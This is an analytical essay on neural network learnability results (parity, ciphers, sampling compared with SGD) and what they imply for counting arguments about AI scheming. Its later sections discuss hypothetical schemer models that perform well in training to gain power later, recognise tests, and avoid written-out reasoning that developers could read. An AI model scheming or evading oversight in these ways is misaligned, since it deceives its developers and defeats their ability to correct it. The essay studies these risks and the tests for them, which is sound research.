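This theorem applies to parity too, because a small network can compute a parity. With enough examples, a random network that fits them would almost certainly give the right parity on new inputs. But gradient descent cannot find such a network, and drawing random networks until one fits would take far too long. Counting weights would wrongly predict success on parity because it leaves out the difficulty of this search. Counting functions, which wrongly predicted failure on addition, also leaves out search difficulty.

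### Random sampling compared with SGD

When SGD succeeds, its probability of finding a particular network that fits the data might be roughly proportional to that network's share of the space of weights. This is called the volume hypothesis. *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2023) tested it by drawing weights at random and keeping the networks that fit all the training examples. With small training sets, these networks were about as accurate on new examples as networks trained with SGD. The researchers concluded that good generalization does not depend strongly on the choice of optimizer.

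The training sets have to be small because guessing quickly becomes impractical as they grow. A random labelling of 16 images into two classes is right on average once in 65,536 attempts, and one of 32 images about once in four billion.

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, argued that the comparison had been unfair to SGD. They obtained 2,000 networks by each method, using 16 images of handwritten 0s and 7s:

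| Method | Average accuracy on new images |
|---|---|
| Random sampling | 82.8% |
| SGD with Chiang and colleagues' initial weights | 83.6% |
| SGD with standard initial weights | 96.3% |

Chiang and colleagues had drawn each initial weight uniformly between −1 and 1. Weights this large make the network's outputs large, so once its predictions are correct, the loss is tiny and training almost stops. The size of the weights doesn't affect random sampling, because rescaling a layer of these networks doesn't change which class they predict.

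When Peleg and Hein started SGD from randomly sampled networks that already fitted the data, it improved nearly all of them. Wider networks did better with SGD but generally not with random sampling. Adding layers made random sampling worse and made SGD worse or left it unchanged. Peleg and Hein attribute the benefit of width to SGD and the effect of depth to the architecture, at least for such small training sets.

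Guessing would give 50%, so this test partly supports both sides. The architecture alone accounts for much of the success, and SGD then removes most of the remaining errors.

In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) found cases where the difference between random sampling and gradient descent is provable. The task is to reconstruct a table of numbers with a simple underlying pattern from limited measurements, by learning several matrices whose product is the table. For some activation functions, random sampling gets worse as the matrices get wider, until it does no better than ignoring the data. Gradient descent is known to do well on problems of this kind. But with more layers and no activation function, random sampling improves until it is perfect. The result on width is compatible with Madhow and Wang's bound, which also becomes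 useless if W grows while the number of examples stays fixed.

Because nobody can test the volume hypothesis on a language model by guessing weights, Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, start from a trained network. They move its weights in random directions, measure how far they can go before its behaviour changes noticeably, and use these distances to estimate the volume of weights that behave alike. For Pythia 31M, a small language model, they estimate that the chance of drawing such weights from the initial distribution is about one in 10^360,000,000.

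Training reached that region anyway, so a region's tiny share of the whole space doesn't indicate whether training can reach it. The volume hypothesis concerns relative shares among networks that fit the data. Scherlis and Belrose found some support for it in an image classifier they had deliberately trained to generalize badly, which occupied a smaller volume than an ordinary one.

These estimates are very sensitive to error. With 31 million weights, making every distance 1% longer would multiply the volume by about 10^134,000. Scherlis and Belrose improved on an earlier method whose estimates were usually millions of orders of magnitude too small, but they say it is still unclear how accurate their own estimates are. They also think SGD probably does not sample exactly in proportion to volume. They find it more plausible that it does so approximately between separate regions of low loss.

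How common useful weights are depends on where one samples, as in Bertrand's paradox. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, made small random changes to the weights of pretrained language models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. In larger models, a greater share of the changes improved the score on a given task. When the models with the 50 best changes voted on answers, they did about as well as models trained with standard reinforcement learning methods using the same training compute, although part of the gain came from better answer formatting. Useful changes were extremely rare around untrained weights. A count over all possible weights is therefore a poor guide to what fine-tuning will find near a pretrained model.

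### Differences among the surviving predictions

When a failure has been proved, the proof's assumptions show what would have to change for learning to succeed. Parity, for example, became learnable with intermediate labels. Failures known mainly from experiments have less definite limits and can shrink as models improve, as the failures on two-hop questions have. But the proofs often cover a simplified learner, so predictions about ordinary SGD still depend partly on experiments.

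The failures also differ in how easy they are to notice. A network trained on a large random parity or a secure cipher does no better than chance on new examples of the kind it trained on, so an ordinary test reveals the problem. A network that learned the rule that stops at 19 passes that test, and so does an agent that runs to the end of the level instead of looking for the coin. In such cases, researchers have had to run experiments to find out which of the possible rules a network learns.

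Counts over weights might help predict that choice, because they compare networks that all fit the training data. So far, though, the theorems and sampling experiments mostly concern accuracy on inputs like those in training. A preference for simple functions would not necessarily favour the intended rule on other inputs, since an unintended rule such as "run right" can be just as simple as "get the coin".

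Many of the hardest targets offer no partial progress. Abbe and Boix-Adserà illustrate this with functions of a few hidden bits among d. In

x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃,

the first term correlates with a single bit. Once the network has found that bit, the second term reveals another, and the third term reveals the last. The function x₁x₂x₃ has no such steps. Learning it with noisy gradient descent takes at least on the order of d³ training steps when the step size and noise are fixed, or 125,000 for 50 bits, constants aside.

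Natural targets may be easier because they contain many intermediate results of this kind, but nobody has shown that this is generally true of images or language. The failed forecasts of overfitting and intractability treated such data as having no helpful structure. But lack of structure does not explain every surviving prediction. Language models are still unreliable at following a long list of updates to a variable and at combining two remembered facts, though both are ordinary, useful tasks.

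## What the surviving results imply for the counting argument about misalignment

The inductive case against the counting argument about misalignment has four steps:

1. Earlier arguments used a theorem or a count of possibilities to predict that neural networks would fail to learn something.
2. Those predictions proved wrong.
3. The counting argument about misalignment is the same kind of argument.
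4. So it is probably wrong too.

Some predictions about what neural networks can't learn proved wrong, but others have held up. Ordinary networks still can't learn large hidden parities or decrypt messages without the key. How much these correct predictions matter for the counting argument depends on whether it is really the same kind of argument as those behind either the correct predictions or the wrong ones.

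### Scoring the record

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule for estimating the chance of another success from a past record. After s successes in n trials, the chance that the next trial succeeds is

(s + 1)/(n + 2).

These five predictions failed: that nobody could learn a grammar without examples marked as wrong, that multilayer perceptrons would be about as limited as single-layer ones, that NP-completeness would keep engineers from training useful networks, that networks with more parameters than examples would overfit, and that a model trained only on text couldn't complete "Three plus five equals". With five failures and no successes, Laplace's rule of succession gives the next prediction a 1 in 7 chance of being correct.

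Now add four that came true: the ones about large parities, ciphers, parity on longer strings, and different behaviour behind equal training scores. The chance rises to 5 in 11. But other choices of cases are just as easy to defend:

| Predictions included | Failed | Came true | Chance for the next one |
|---|---|---|---|
| The five failures | 5 | 0 | 1/7 |
| The five failures and four successes | 5 | 4 | 5/11 |
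| Only those that weight all functions equally | 1 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Only those about a new kind of input after successful training | 0 | 2 | 3/4 |

The tally of successes and failures is also weak evidence about the true success rate. Nobody has a complete list of such predictions, and the cases counted here are successes that survived and failures that became well-known mistakes. If researchers had made 100 predictions of this sort, someone could pick out four successes and five failures whether 10 or 90 of them were right.

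Like counting arguments, Laplace's rule relies on the principle of indifference, since it treats every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely at the start. Critics of counting arguments therefore have a further reason to avoid it. A common alternative gives more weight to rates near 0 and 100%, which lowers the estimate from 1/7 to 1/12.

A record this short also could not justify Belrose and Pope's estimate that the chance of scheming is perhaps 0.1% or less. Under Laplace's rule, an estimate of 0.1% would require 998 failures and no successes. And the conclusion of a bad argument may still be true for other reasons.

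### Strict and hazy counting

Belrose and Pope's main argument in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* is a parody that uses the same kind of counting to conclude that neural networks should overfit. The parody is enough by itself to show that this form of argument is unreliable, even if many other predictions come true.

Critics of the counting argument blame the principle of indifference, which treats every possibility as equally likely. A tumbling die can come to rest in any orientation, but if all were equally likely, dice would often stop balanced on an edge or a corner.

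Carlsmith separates two versions of the counting argument. Suppose training rewards a model for collecting gold coins within an episode, roughly the period over which training pushes it to perform well. A model that isn't scheming has to value those coins, the reward itself, or something that closely tracks them. A schemer could value paperclips, staples or happiness over all time, and collect coins only to gain power later. The "strict" version goes directly from the larger number of possible schemers to the conclusion that SGD will probably select one.

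Carlsmith has trouble making sense of that step, because SGD may favour one type of model over another. He compares this to guessing where Bob ate dinner. A city might have ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, but if Bob prefers Mexican food, he may well have gone to a Mexican restaurant.

The conclusion of the "hazy" argument is only that scheming deserves substantial weight, but the number of goals still matters. Carlsmith wouldn't give similar weight, for example, to the idea that a model performs well in training because it wants the laboratory's staff to get raises. He calls the hazy argument "unprincipled and informal".

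Belrose and Pope think their objection applies equally to this version. There also seem to be many ways to overfit, so the same reasoning would give overfitting substantial weight, and that prediction turned out to be wrong.

Carlsmith replied that it may have been reasonable to give overfitting substantial weight before anyone knew whether SGD avoids it. He extended the story about Bob by adding 1,000 cinemas and 100 golf courses to his city. We can infer little about where Bob had dinner from the fact that he played golf last week, even though cinemas outnumber golf courses. Similarly, knowing that SGD avoids overfitting does little to help us predict scheming, unless the same bias explains both. If SGD is biased toward models that behave consistently in training and testing, a schemer might count as consistent, since it pursues the same goal in both.

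I think the story understates the connection between overfitting and scheming. Golf and dinner have little in common, whereas the same training process determines both whether a network overfits and whether it schemes. But Carlsmith is right that the connection could favour either side. The overfitting prediction failed, which shows that a uniform count is a poor model of SGD, and a better model might imply that schemers are either more or less likely.

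He also asked what should replace indifference in ordinary cases. If one of a town's 1,000 residents is a murderer and we know nothing else, 1 in 1,000 seems a sensible probability for each resident, because our evidence is the same for everyone and swapping two names would change nothing.

Carlsmith notes that once a model is scheming, the content of its goal no longer affects how it behaves in training, so training may do little to favor a goal of making paperclips over one of making staples. But a schemer differs from other models because it has to do extra reasoning about how to serve its goal by performing well. The number of possible goals may therefore help explain why a schemer's goal would be hard to predict, but we can't tell from it whether a model will be a schemer.

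### Functions, weights and programs

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher who has made counting arguments himself, objected that Belrose and Pope count functions when they should count parameterizations, meaning the weight settings or programs that produce a function.

Suppose the training data are points on a straight line. A vast number of programs draw that line, because the line needs only a short program and the leftover space can contain anything. This holds even though there appears to be only one way to learn the line and a huge number of ways to memorize the points and do something else elsewhere. Counting programs therefore leads us to expect that networks will generalize, as counting weight settings did in the previous section, so the overfitting parody doesn't work against this count.

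Applying the method to scheming is much harder. Suppose each model is a program of L bits. A model that needs k of those bits leaves L − k free, so 2^(L−k) programs implement it. Leave out everything that schemers and other models have in common, and suppose that:

- specifying the intended goal takes 300 bits
- a schemer can have almost any goal, but needs 100 bits for its extra reasoning

Schemers then outnumber models with the intended goal by 2²⁰⁰ to 1. But Carlsmith points out that both kinds of model need detailed concepts, such as honesty and human values. If the model already stores a million concepts, pointing to the right one takes only about 20 bits. In that case, models with the intended goal outnumber schemers by 2⁸⁰ to 1.

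I invented these numbers to show how much the answer depends on two quantities that nobody has measured. Carlsmith guesses that the disadvantage of a schemer's extra reasoning outweighs the advantage of its simpler goal.

Hubinger agreed that nobody understands the space of network weights well enough to do the count effectively. Belrose replied that a correct count would use the actual distribution of initial weights, so it wouldn't rely on indifference. By then the two sides were partly disagreeing about what to call a counting argument. Even a correct count could mislead, since counting weights predicts, incorrectly, that networks will learn parity.

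AI researcher Alex Turner makes a similar criticism in the memo *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*. Turner wrote two papers based on counting arguments about power-seeking but now calls such arguments irrelevant. He says a repaired argument about scheming would have to estimate how much of weight space leads to scheming, which is far harder than counting functions.

His memo covers models that developers scale up, pretrain on text and then adjust lightly with human feedback, but not systems deliberately trained to act autonomously. One respondent to *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* agreed that such light training probably doesn't produce a schemer, but put the chance nearer 5% than 0.1%. Carlsmith's 25% estimate is for goal-directed models that understand their situation and have trained on long, varied real-world tasks. These estimates conflict less than they seem to because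 they are partly about different systems.

### Whether there is a goal to count

A defender of the counting argument could accept that the principle of indifference fails for behaviour but still apply it to goals. The philosopher Michael Huemer suggests using the principle only for whatever is most fundamental in explaining an outcome. If a model had a separate "goal slot" whose contents determined its behaviour, counting goals might be legitimate.

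Belrose and Pope reject this picture. They expect networks to learn many context-dependent habits, which people may describe as a goal. They imagine a hospital planning system in which a language model proposes operation plans and a classifier picks the one it rates least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. They expect that, with enough plans to choose from, the system would find odd ones that fool the classifier, such as cleaning the operating room forever, rather than plot against lawyers. An internal score like the classifier's needn't become a goal of the whole system.

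Carlsmith answered that people do act on explicit goals, as when someone buys a flight because they want to visit New York, and that a sufficiently strategic AI system could too. He agreed that scheming is a much stranger hypothesis if models have goals only in a loose sense. But even if a model has a real goal slot, the goals that could fill it aren't all equally likely, because training still influences which one ends up there.

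### Arguments from the space of all minds

*IABIED Book Review* (2026) examines *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that building superintelligent AI would lead to human extinction. The review describes human values as a tiny target among all possible goals, and current training as a poor way to aim at it. It compares Yudkowsky and Soares's confidence to knowing that you won't win the lottery without knowing which number will come up.

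Comparing training to a lottery assumes that all goals are equally likely to result, which is what has to be proved. A lottery's organizers make every ticket equally likely to win, but nobody has shown that training does the same for goals.

Gyges objects that developers don't draw at random from the space of possible minds. They train on data produced mostly by humans and build on existing systems, which they can study first. He accepts that careless developers could cause a disaster, but denies that the size of the space makes one inevitable.

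In another exchange that year, a defender of the counting argument said that almost any probability distribution over goals makes friendly goals very unlikely, unless someone builds in a lot of specific information. The other writer replied that hardly any of the DNA sequences that could produce an animal as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution often produces legs.

Training on human data builds in a lot of specific information, but we can't determine from the size of the space of possibilities whether it's the right information.

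### How much each training step selects

The strongest argument that the surviving results are relevant comes from a reply to the counting argument. Cars can be built even though most arrangements of car parts aren't cars. In Carlsmith's numerical example, there are 2¹⁰⁰ schemer-like goals for every other goal that performs well. If each step of gradient descent can at least halve the set of remaining goals, 100 steps are enough to overcome those odds, and a large training run may have more than a million steps.

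There are 2¹⁰⁰ parities on 100 bits. With a million examples per query, a statistical-query learner needs around 10²⁴ queries to find the right one, because nearly all the candidates produce the same answers. Gradient descent would need only about 100 steps if each step halved the number of candidates. Even many training steps rule out few candidates when the data hardly distinguish between them.

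This is a problem for the car-parts reply, since a successful schemer performs well in training because doing so serves its goal. If it earned exactly the same reward as an honest model, the reward would not lead SGD to favor either one. Selection between them would have to come from an inductive bias or from some disadvantage of scheming. Carlsmith thinks the extra reasoning that scheming requires may be a large enough disadvantage to matter, and that developers could increase it by putting models under time pressure.

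Parity therefore undermines the assumption that a long training run must select strongly against schemers. It doesn't show that training selects for them.

### Failing to learn and learning the wrong thing

Parity and cipher results also predict a different outcome, that training finds no good model, and any ordinary test would expose this failure. The counting argument about misalignment assumes that a model does well in training and concerns why it does well. We therefore can't use these results to determine which of several good models training would find.

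Some of these results make scheming look harder to learn. Gradient descent struggles with targets that offer no partial progress, and Carlsmith asks whether SGD could turn an honest model into a schemer through small changes that each improve its reward. Scheming might increase reward only once a model has a long-term goal, understands its training and sees the connection between the two. But understanding the training process and planning ahead could each be useful for other reasons. If so, training might develop most of what scheming requires, one part at a time.

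Belrose and Pope also argue that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour dramatically in response to subtle cues. Transformers' trouble with parity is evidence for this bias. But a function that depends on a single symbol has an average sensitivity of only 1, compared with 100 for the parity of 100 bits, and the "Alice" and "Bob" experiment showed that a model can learn to answer or refuse depending on one label. A bias toward low sensitivity doesn't rule out such a switch, provided the model can recognize the cue.

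Their other objection is that scheming seems to require chains of if-then reasoning, which would be hard to implement if deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones. The results on combining facts partly support this, because language models do badly on questions with four or more hops when they can't write out intermediate steps. A model that needed many steps to plan its deception might have to write them out, where a developer could read them. But a scheme may need only a few steps, or training might turn it into a habit that takes little reasoning.

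### Length failures and hidden differences

Models that fail on longer inputs, or that differ despite equal training scores, are a closer comparison to misalignment. In both cases, training appears to succeed, but the model then does something else on new inputs. *IABIED Book Review* gives CoinRun as an example, noting that the training levels fit other goals besides getting the coin, such as reaching the end of the level or going to something yellow or round.

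These cases support the worry behind the counting argument, because a wrong rule or goal can be common and persist despite a good training score.

The surviving results don't support treating every strategy that fits the training data as equally likely. The CoinRun agents consistently learned, across seeds, to run to the end of the level rather than to the coin, which would be very unlikely if training had picked a fitting strategy at random. A later comment on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* also cites how easily moving the coin in a few training levels reduced the problem.

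The successful forecasts about longer inputs used facts about the learner. Researchers expected transformers to handle majority better than parity because a transformer can compare counts at any length but can't easily tell whether a count is even. On either task, a learner could fit the shorter strings and do anything on longer ones, so counting the possible continuations would have led researchers to predict the same failure on both.

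Scheming could still be harder to fix than the coin problem. Adding varied levels helped because the agent ran past the coin in some of them and lost reward. A schemer that recognized the new levels as training would behave well in those too. According to another comment on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, nearly any goal fits the training data if the model is capable enough to scheme, but counting provides negligible evidence if such scheming is unrealistic for other reasons.

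So the comparison depends on when a model becomes able to recognize that it is being trained. Carlsmith notes that before then, training penalizes a schemer-like goal whenever the goal reduces the model's reward, much as it penalized missing the coin. He suggests testing models on deliberately difficult cases before they understand their situation.

### What would make the argument stronger

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) criticizes Yudkowsky and Soares for relying on vague theoretical arguments, parables and analogies. The parity forecast sets a useful standard for a better argument. It specified a learner, a network with ordinary initial weights trained by gradient descent, and measured how much of the gradient depended on the target. It also made a testable prediction that accuracy on large random subsets would fall to chance.

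Anyone making a misalignment argument would also first have to specify the learner. "SGD" isn't specific enough, because the initial weights, the data and the type of training all affect what a network learns. The conclusion may be different for pretraining followed by light human feedback than for months of reinforcement learning on long tasks.

The counting argument would then need probabilities that come from that training process, such as estimates of how much of the reachable weight space leads to each goal, or of how much reward a model loses by scheming. Current methods are far from providing these, since volume estimates for even a small language model are extremely sensitive to error.

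The argument would also have to predict something that its critics don't. If training draws from a wide range of goals, repeated runs on the same data should produce schemers with noticeably different goals. Belrose and Pope expect a model's apparent goals to follow patterns of behaviour in its training data, which suggests much less variation. Researchers could train many small models on data that fit several goals and write down how often each goal should appear before testing the models. Brown and Young made a start by predicting maze agents' preferences from their training history, but those agents weren't hiding anything.

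Testing for scheming itself is harder, because a capable schemer would try to pass the test. Carlsmith proposes traps that look like real opportunities to escape, and tools for examining a model's internals. His account also implies that if scheming takes much extra reasoning, time pressure should make it less common, an effect that a simple count of goals gives no reason to expect.

Belrose and Pope's 0.1% estimate should meet the same standard. They list several inductive biases that might work against scheming but don't calculate a probability from any of them.
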